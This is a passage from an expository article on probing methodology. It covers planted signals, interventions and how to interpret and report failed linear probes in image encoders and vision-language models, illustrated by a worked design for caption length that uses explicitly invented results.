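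The test could thus rule out a strong linear signal, but it would probably miss a signal as weak as the one Truong measured. Truong therefore makes no claims about signals below the threshold or about nonlinear ones.

### Planting a change in the images

Planting a signal in the vectors tests only the probe and its data. Planting a change in the images also tests the encoder and the readout. If a probe detects the planted signal but not the image change, the encoder or the readout has weakened the change. If it detects neither, the probe or its data may be at fault.

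In 2023, Rashtchian and colleagues applied 30 alterations to ImageNet photographs in an early example of a probing test whose failure would count as evidence. The alterations were easy to see, so the researchers expected a perfect score to be possible and wrote that "any errors from the probe indicate a lack of information in the embedding". All six encoders passed, with accuracies from 93.05% to 98.27% for probes with a hidden layer.

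A probe can miss information that an embedding contains. SimCLR, an encoder trained on images alone, ends with a projection to 128 numbers. A linear probe on those numbers scored 72.17%, a probe with 128 hidden units scored 75.79%, and one with about 16,000 hidden units scored 82.83%. More than a third of the linear probe's errors therefore came from the probe. If people can see something in an image, the information is in the image, but a perfect score also requires a probe that can extract that information from the embedding without error.

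The probe must also be trained on the alteration it is supposed to detect. In a second task, Rashtchian and colleagues tested probes on versions of an alteration that were missing from the training data. When the images had a new artistic style called "Pasta", probes on CLIP recognised over 70% of them as restyled. Probes on MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images, recognised under 4%, below the 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes. The MAE probes often classified restyled images as unaltered or filtered. This shows that the rule they had learned did not transfer to the new style, but not that MAE's vectors lack information about it.

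A researcher could find a detection limit by applying one alteration at many strengths. Rashtchian and colleagues used two strengths each of Gaussian blur, motion blur and noise, and the most common error was mistaking the stronger Gaussian blur for the weaker. With ten strengths, starting from one too faint to see, they could have reported the weakest blur that each combination of encoder and probe could detect.

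### Intervention

An intervention changes only the vector. If the output of a downstream system then changes as we would expect if the property had changed, the change to the vector must have carried information about the property, whether or not a probe can decode it.

The interventions in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) used function vectors in language models. A function vector is a model's average internal vector after prompts with worked examples of a task, minus its average after prompts without them. Adding it to the last token's vector can make the model perform the task, such as naming a country's capital, without examples. Nadaf tested 12 tasks on each of six models, for a total of 72 cases.

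Nadaf also tried to decode the correct answers from the models' internal vectors without the intervention. Applying the model's own output layer to earlier layers (the "logit lens") worked in 61 cases. A version that first rescales and shifts the coordinates worked in one more, and probes with a hidden layer worked in another five. In the remaining five cases, every decoder failed, although steering with function vectors reached accuracies between 0.46 and 0.90.

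The function vectors themselves give the clearest evidence of hidden information. The steered and unsteered runs differed only in the added vector, so that vector must have carried the instruction. Yet someone who had only decoded the vectors through the output layer would have thought them useless. The decoded words were incoherent, even for tasks on which steering was over 90% accurate. On average, at most 3.5% of the 50 highest-scoring words were correct answers.

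The five undecodable cases are weaker evidence because successful steering does not show that the answer was already in the vector the decoders read. The decoders read the vectors before steering, and the model's later layers can also draw on the vectors of earlier tokens, including the word the task is about.

Three of the five cases also involved the colours of objects, where the probe had almost no room to succeed. It had to beat probes trained on shuffled answers by five percentage points, but there are so few common colours that those probes already had the right one among their top ten guesses 88% to 99% of the time. Each task also had only 60 to 95 inputs, which gave the probes little to learn from. Nadaf acknowledges that a larger probe might succeed.

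Interventions work on embeddings too. Uselis and colleagues edited CLIP's scene vectors by replacing one object's vector with another's. Even when the object vectors came from single-object images, the edited vector of a two-object CLEVR scene was closest to the intended scene 97% of the time. For caption length, the researcher could replace a merged embedding in a search system with one made from the same photograph and a longer caption. If the search then returns results with longer captions, the embedding carries length, but if it doesn't, the embedding may still carry length that the search does not use.

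### A complete design for caption length

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the average of a text vector and an image vector, each with 1,024 numbers, encodes the caption's length. The photograph counts and scores below are invented but consistent with the formulas above.

The researcher picks 55,000 MS-COCO photographs that have one caption of at most 9 words and another of at least 13. Each photograph provides one example with the short caption and one with the long caption, so the probe cannot predict the label from the image alone. The training set has 40,000 photographs (80,000 vectors), the validation set 5,000 and the test set 10,000. Both examples from a photograph go into the same set.

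The claim covers linear probes and probes with one hidden layer of 250 units. The smallest effect of interest is a signal that would let the best decoder reach 55% accuracy ($\delta/\sigma=0.25$). By the finite-sample formula, a linear probe with this much data would then score about 53.7%.

**Scaling.** The researcher runs everything twice, on the original vectors and on vectors scaled to norm 1, because the norm can encode sentence length. When Klubička and Kelleher probed averaged GloVe vectors for sentence length, the AUC was 0.948 with the original vectors, 0.938 after they randomised the norms, and 0.548 when only the norm was left. The norm therefore held a little of the information about length, most of which was available without the norm.

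| Check | Invented result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels, 100 runs | 95% of scores are below 50.8% | A higher score is unlikely to be luck |
| Image vector alone | Exactly 50% | Nothing has leaked from the image |
| Comparison of each long-short pair | No two merged vectors are identical | There is no proof of absence |
| Untrained text encoder, five draws | 55–59% | The probe can read length from merged vectors |
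| Fine-tuned text encoder | 97% | The labels and the data are sound |
| Planted shifts of $\delta/\sigma=$ 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 | The probe finds the last two in over 95% of runs | The detection limit is at most 0.2, below the effect of interest |

A probe trained on the image vector alone must score exactly 50%, because the vector is identical for the two examples of each photograph, so the probe gets one right and one wrong. Any other score means there is a mistake in the code or the data.

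The researcher can now run the real experiment. The table gives a conclusion for each outcome, assuming the checks came out as above unless the row lists a different result.

| Outcome (invented) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The linear probe scores 58% | The merged embedding holds caption length in a linear form |
| The linear probe scores 50.4%, the hidden-layer probe 57% | It holds caption length, but not in a form that the linear probe found |
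| Both score 50.4%, and so do probes on the text vector alone | Any linear signal is weaker than the effect of interest, and the text vector is already at fault |
| Both score 50.4%, but a linear probe on the text vector scores 60% | The text vector holds caption length, but variation from the images drowns it |
| Both score 50.4%, and the detection limit is 0.8 | The data cannot exclude signals that would allow up to 66% accuracy |
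| Both score 50.4%, and the fine-tuned encoder scores 52% | The labels, the data or the fine-tuning may be at fault |

The third outcome requires a planted-signal test on the text vectors as well, since their detection limit may differ.

In the fourth outcome, averaging cannot have cancelled the signal. Both classes contain the same photographs, so the difference between the class averages of the merged vectors is exactly half the difference for the text vectors, and the images can only add variation. An accuracy of 60% on the text vector corresponds to $\delta/\sigma\approx0.51$. For the merged vector's ratio to fall below 0.2, the image vectors must vary at least 2.3 times as much as the text vectors in the relevant direction.

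The researcher can confirm this by subtracting one of each photograph's two merged vectors from the other, which removes the image completely. A probe that predicts from the difference which caption is longer should be right about 64% of the time, if the two text vectors vary independently.

### What the design cannot prove

Even the third outcome would not show that the mutual information between the embedding and caption length is zero, and the absence of identical pairs suggests that it is not. The design supports a claim only about information that two probe families can use, and only for signals of at least a certain size.

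A planted signal shows how large an effect the probe can detect, but only for that kind of signal. A probe that finds a constant shift of 0.2 standard deviations may miss a much larger effect that depends on several coordinates at once. Researchers can plant other kinds of signal, but they can't plant every kind. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) concludes that low linear scores rule out a linear model of the chosen factors, but not other structure.

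The result also applies only to captions like those in the test. Comparing captions of at most 9 words with captions of at least 13 doesn't test whether the embedding distinguishes 10 words from 11. If the probe succeeds, it may have used the number of objects mentioned, since longer captions tend to mention more of them. To test for length apart from content, the researcher would have to lengthen captions with words that add no meaning.

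## Reading and reporting failed probes in vision-language models

Vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, have three parts. An image encoder, often taken from CLIP or SigLIP, turns the picture into patch tokens. A connecting layer converts these tokens into vectors the language model can process. The language model then combines the vectors with the question and writes the answer. When the answer is wrong, researchers probe each stage to find the fault.

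If a probe scores well at one stage but the model still answers incorrectly, this suggests that the problem lies in a later stage. In *Response Wide Shut?*, linear probes on the averaged output of LLaVA-1.5's encoder distinguished 15 dog breeds with 91.9% accuracy. Probes after the connecting layer reached 88.7%, but the model itself answered only 19.9% of the questions correctly. The language model had received enough information to name most of the breeds but did not. The comparison slightly favours the probes, which were trained on 1,500 labelled photographs of these breeds, while only 0.17% of the model's fine-tuning data concerned dog breeds.

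A low probe score does not locate the fault, because it may come from the readout, the data or the classifier. A vision-language model's own answers provide another check. If the model answers more accurately than it could from the question alone, as LLaVA-1.5 does on left and right, the information must have been present at both earlier stages, even if the probes there scored low.

### Answers that beat the probe

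*Response Wide Shut?* reports a case in which a vision-language model outscored probes of its image embeddings. Each picture showed two objects, and the task was to say whether one was left of, right of, above or below the other. For the larger LLaVA-1.5, probes scored 50.5% on the encoder's output and 49.0% after the connecting layer, but the model itself answered 74.0% correctly. A language model without the picture scored 25.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so LLaVA's answers must have depended on the picture.

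*Response Wide Shut?* nevertheless holds the encoder "responsible for the loss of information" and suggests that the language model's training makes up for part of the loss. Although training can teach the language model to use the information it receives, it cannot restore a fact about a particular picture that the encoder has lost.

The score of 50% probably has a simpler cause, which is that the probe receives the picture but not the question. The same picture has the label "left" if the question is where the dog is relative to the cat, and "right" if it is where the cat is relative to the dog. If both questions are equally common, even a perfect image-only probe can only tell horizontal from vertical arrangements and then guess, which gives 50%. The encoder probes for all seven models scored between 47.0% and 50.5%. After the connecting layer, the only score clearly above 51% was 57.0%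 for InstructBLIP, whose connecting layer is designed to take in the question too. The study's control for its probes, shuffling the labels, cannot reveal this problem.

Probes on single patches can also do worse than the model itself. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL on diagrams of five lettered nodes joined by arrows. Linear probes on single patch tokens in the encoder stayed close to chance on the colour of the line between nodes A and B, but the model named that colour correctly 80.6% of the time, where guessing gives 12.5%. A patch in the middle of the line shows its colour but may not show which nodes the line joins.

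Yoshida and colleagues confirmed that these patches mattered by replacing every patch token on which the probe beat chance with an average vector at a late encoder layer. This lowered the model's accuracy on line colour by 32.9 percentage points more than replacing the same number of random patches did. They are suitably careful in writing that such properties are harder to decode linearly from individual vectors, and in acknowledging that the signal may be nonlinear or spread over several positions.

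A model may also work out a property only while it writes its answer. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) asked three models about scatter plots. Probes on the language part of LLaMA-3.2 largely failed to predict the distance between two points, yet the model got 56.6% of the distance questions right. It listed coordinates in all its answers to these questions and then calculated the distance, so its vectors did not need to contain it beforehand.

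### Different readouts at different stages

Tartaglini and colleagues' probes identified the positions of single points with 100% accuracy in the encoders of all three models. Scores were lower in the language models, and dropped sharply in LLaVA-OneVision. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the hand-off from vision to language.

The two sets of probes, however, had different inputs. The encoder probe received all the patch tokens joined end to end, which for LLaMA-3.2 means 1,601 vectors of 1,280 numbers, or about two million numbers per picture. The language probe received only the tokens of the written prompt. In LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3, the language model's input also includes the image tokens, which later layers can still use, and LLaMA-3.2 brings in the image features again at regular intervals. A low score on the prompt tokens therefore shows only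 that a linear probe could not read the position from those tokens at that layer, and the position may still have survived the hand-off. Probing the image tokens on both sides of the connecting layer, with the same readout, would test the hand-off directly.

Tartaglini and colleagues found better evidence for a bottleneck without using probes. When they supplied the correct coordinates as text, LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision improved substantially on the basic tasks overall, so both models had difficulty reading off coordinates. LLaMA-3.2 did not improve on distances, probably because it also made arithmetic errors. On tasks with up to 128 points, such as judging a correlation, the correct coordinates made all three models worse. A model can therefore show a drop between two probe scores and also have several other faults.

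Before running the probes, Tartaglini and colleagues planned to conclude that the coordinates were "simply not represented in the vision encoder" if probes failed in both the encoder and the language model. A footnote makes the narrower, defensible claim that a failed probe shows only that the coordinates can't be linearly decoded. The encoder probes succeeded, so they never drew the stronger conclusion.

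### A low score that more data reversed

An October 2026 study of objects built from coloured blocks shows how wrong the stronger reading can be. Each object had 10 to 15 blocks and was shown from two opposite sides. The task was to count the blocks of each of twelve colours, and an answer was correct only if all twelve counts were right. People answered correctly for 93.3% of objects, and the best of 16 models did so for 7.2%.

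Linear probes on the averaged patch tokens did no better. Across 14 frozen encoders, they recovered all the counts for at most 3.5% of objects. But exact agreement is a strict measure, because if each of twelve counts were right 75% of the time, independently of the others, all twelve would be right only 3.2% of the time. When the researchers retrained each probe 1,000 times on shuffled labels, the average error per colour was about 0.71 blocks, compared with 0.40 to 0.62 with the real labels. The averaged tokens therefore contained some information about the counts.

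Each of these probes was trained on only about 80 objects, so the researchers trained new ones on up to 800, using either the averages or an attention readout over all the tokens. The table gives the share of objects for which the probe got every count right.

| Vectors and readout | 200 objects | 400 objects | 800 objects | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B encoder, average | 12.0% | 17.0% | 21.0% | 3.0% |
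| Qwen3.5-27B encoder, attention | 14.7% | 42.0% | 61.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B connecting layer, attention | 28.0% | 49.7% | 65.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B encoder, attention | 10.0% | 29.7% | 44.7% | 4.0% |

With 200 objects, the score was almost twice as high after the connecting layer as before it. Since the connecting layer cannot add information, it must have made the counts easier to learn from a small sample. Likewise, a lower score at a later stage may mean only that a property has become harder to learn.

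The attention scores were still rising at 800 objects, so they are not upper limits. A different readout, which estimates counts from each token and adds them up, reached 77.0% on the Qwen encoder but only 37.3% on Gemma's. Fine-tuning only the language part of Qwen3.5-27B raised the model's own score from 3.0% to 68.6%, which confirms that the counts had reached the language part.

The researchers wrote that scores near the shuffled-label level show that their averaged-feature probes recovered limited information, not necessarily that the information was missing. They kept this interpretation for tasks they did not repeat with more data, such as judging whether an object's silhouette is symmetrical, where most encoders stayed near that level.

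### High scores need references too

A high score must also be valid before we can rule out one stage as the source of a failure and suspect the next. In pilot runs, Yoshida and colleagues' probes reached 100% on some patches by reading the patch's own colour, without identifying node A. The researchers fixed this by adding training diagrams without the target and a "target missing" class.

Yoshida and colleagues' criterion for success is more doubtful. They count a property as decodable if the probe beats chance at any position, and they summarise each layer by its best patch. For the direction of an arrow, each layout had 200 test diagrams, so the accuracy of a guessing probe has a standard error of 3.5 points. The best of 100 independent guessing probes, one per patch, would score about 59% on average. Real patches are not independent, and the extra class lowers a guessing probe's score,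 but a fair baseline would come from repeating the whole search with shuffled labels. The baseline matters because they contrast decodable arrow directions with the model's answers, which were right only 53.9% of the time. The intervention doesn't settle this, because answers near chance have little room to get worse. The rise in probe accuracy at the words that name the two nodes is stronger evidence.

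Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of a picture that a question was about. On 83 pictures where this barely affected the output of Qwen3-VL, linear probes on the encoders of six models distinguished blurred from clean pictures with 72% to 79% accuracy. Blurring changed the models' most likely answer in only 2% to 11% of cases. Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first and reports a gap of 0.66 to 0.71 between encoder and language model.

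That number is inflated, because a probe that guesses is right half the time and would show a gap of 0.5 over a model that never changes its answer. The probe also detects blur, not the answer to the question. If a blurred spoon is still recognisable, a model asked whether there is a spoon should give the same answer as before.

Zhang's matched control consists of pictures on which blurring did change the output. The probes scored 86% to 91% on these pictures, so they can clearly detect blur. The lower scores on the insensitive pictures may mean that the blur was less visible in them, which would also help explain why the answers did not change. A nonlinear kernel probe gained at most two points, but Zhang tried it only on a separate CLIP encoder, with about 133 training vectors at a time, which may be too few to reveal a nonlinear signal. Zhang rightly calls the probe scores lower bounds.

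### What the controls rule out

The five studies guard against different errors, and none of them covers the whole list of rival explanations.

| Subject | Main controls | What they exclude | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | Shuffled labels, a language model without the picture | Success from the class proportions or from language alone | The missing question, averaging, nonlinear signals |
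| Scatter plots | Coordinate pairs absent from training, correct coordinates supplied as text | Memorised positions, an encoder that lost the coordinates | The different readouts in the encoder and the language model |
| Diagrams | A "target missing" class, random patches replaced for comparison | Reading a patch's own colour, general damage from replacing tokens | Picking the best patch, signals spread over several patches |
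| Blurred pictures | Pictures with sensitive answers, a kernel probe on one encoder | Probes that cannot detect blur at all | The small sample, blur that should not affect the answer |
| Coloured blocks | 1,000 label shuffles, more data, readouts over all tokens | Chance, and absence as the reason for the low counting scores | Low scores on tasks that the researchers did not repeat |

### What to report

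A published failure should include enough detail for readers to work out which explanations remain:

- **Probe.** State the probe family, the range of settings tried and the accuracy on the training set.
- **Readout.** Name the model version, the layer, the tokens and the way of combining them, and say whether the probe received the question. Use the same readout at every stage under comparison.
- **Data.** Give the number of independent training and test examples, a learning curve, and the number of layers and positions searched.
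- **References.** Report the score with shuffled labels after the same search, the score from the question alone, the performance of people on the same pictures and the model's own answers to the same questions. Add the detection limit for a planted signal.

How strong the conclusion can be depends on this evidence. Suppose, in an invented experiment, that probes fail to identify the direction of an arrow in a diagram. Three possible conclusions, from weakest to strongest, are:

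1. "Linear probes on single patch tokens identified the direction in 50.5% of 1,000 test diagrams, where guessing gives 50%." This needs only correct labels and the details listed above. It describes one experiment and makes no claim about the encoder.
2. "Linear probes and networks with one hidden layer, given all the patch tokens, recover too little about the direction to exceed 55% accuracy." The whole confidence interval must lie below 55%, and the learning curve must be flat. The same probes must also find planted signals, linear and nonlinear, that would allow 55%. The claim could be true even of a model that answers correctly, because the language model may decode the tokens in a way that these probes cannot.
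3. "The encoder loses the direction of the arrow in these diagrams." No set of low scores is enough for this. The researcher has to show that diagrams differing only in the arrow's direction get identical patch tokens, for example because the encoder shrinks the picture until both versions have the same pixels. If the complete model reliably tells such diagrams apart, the claim is false.
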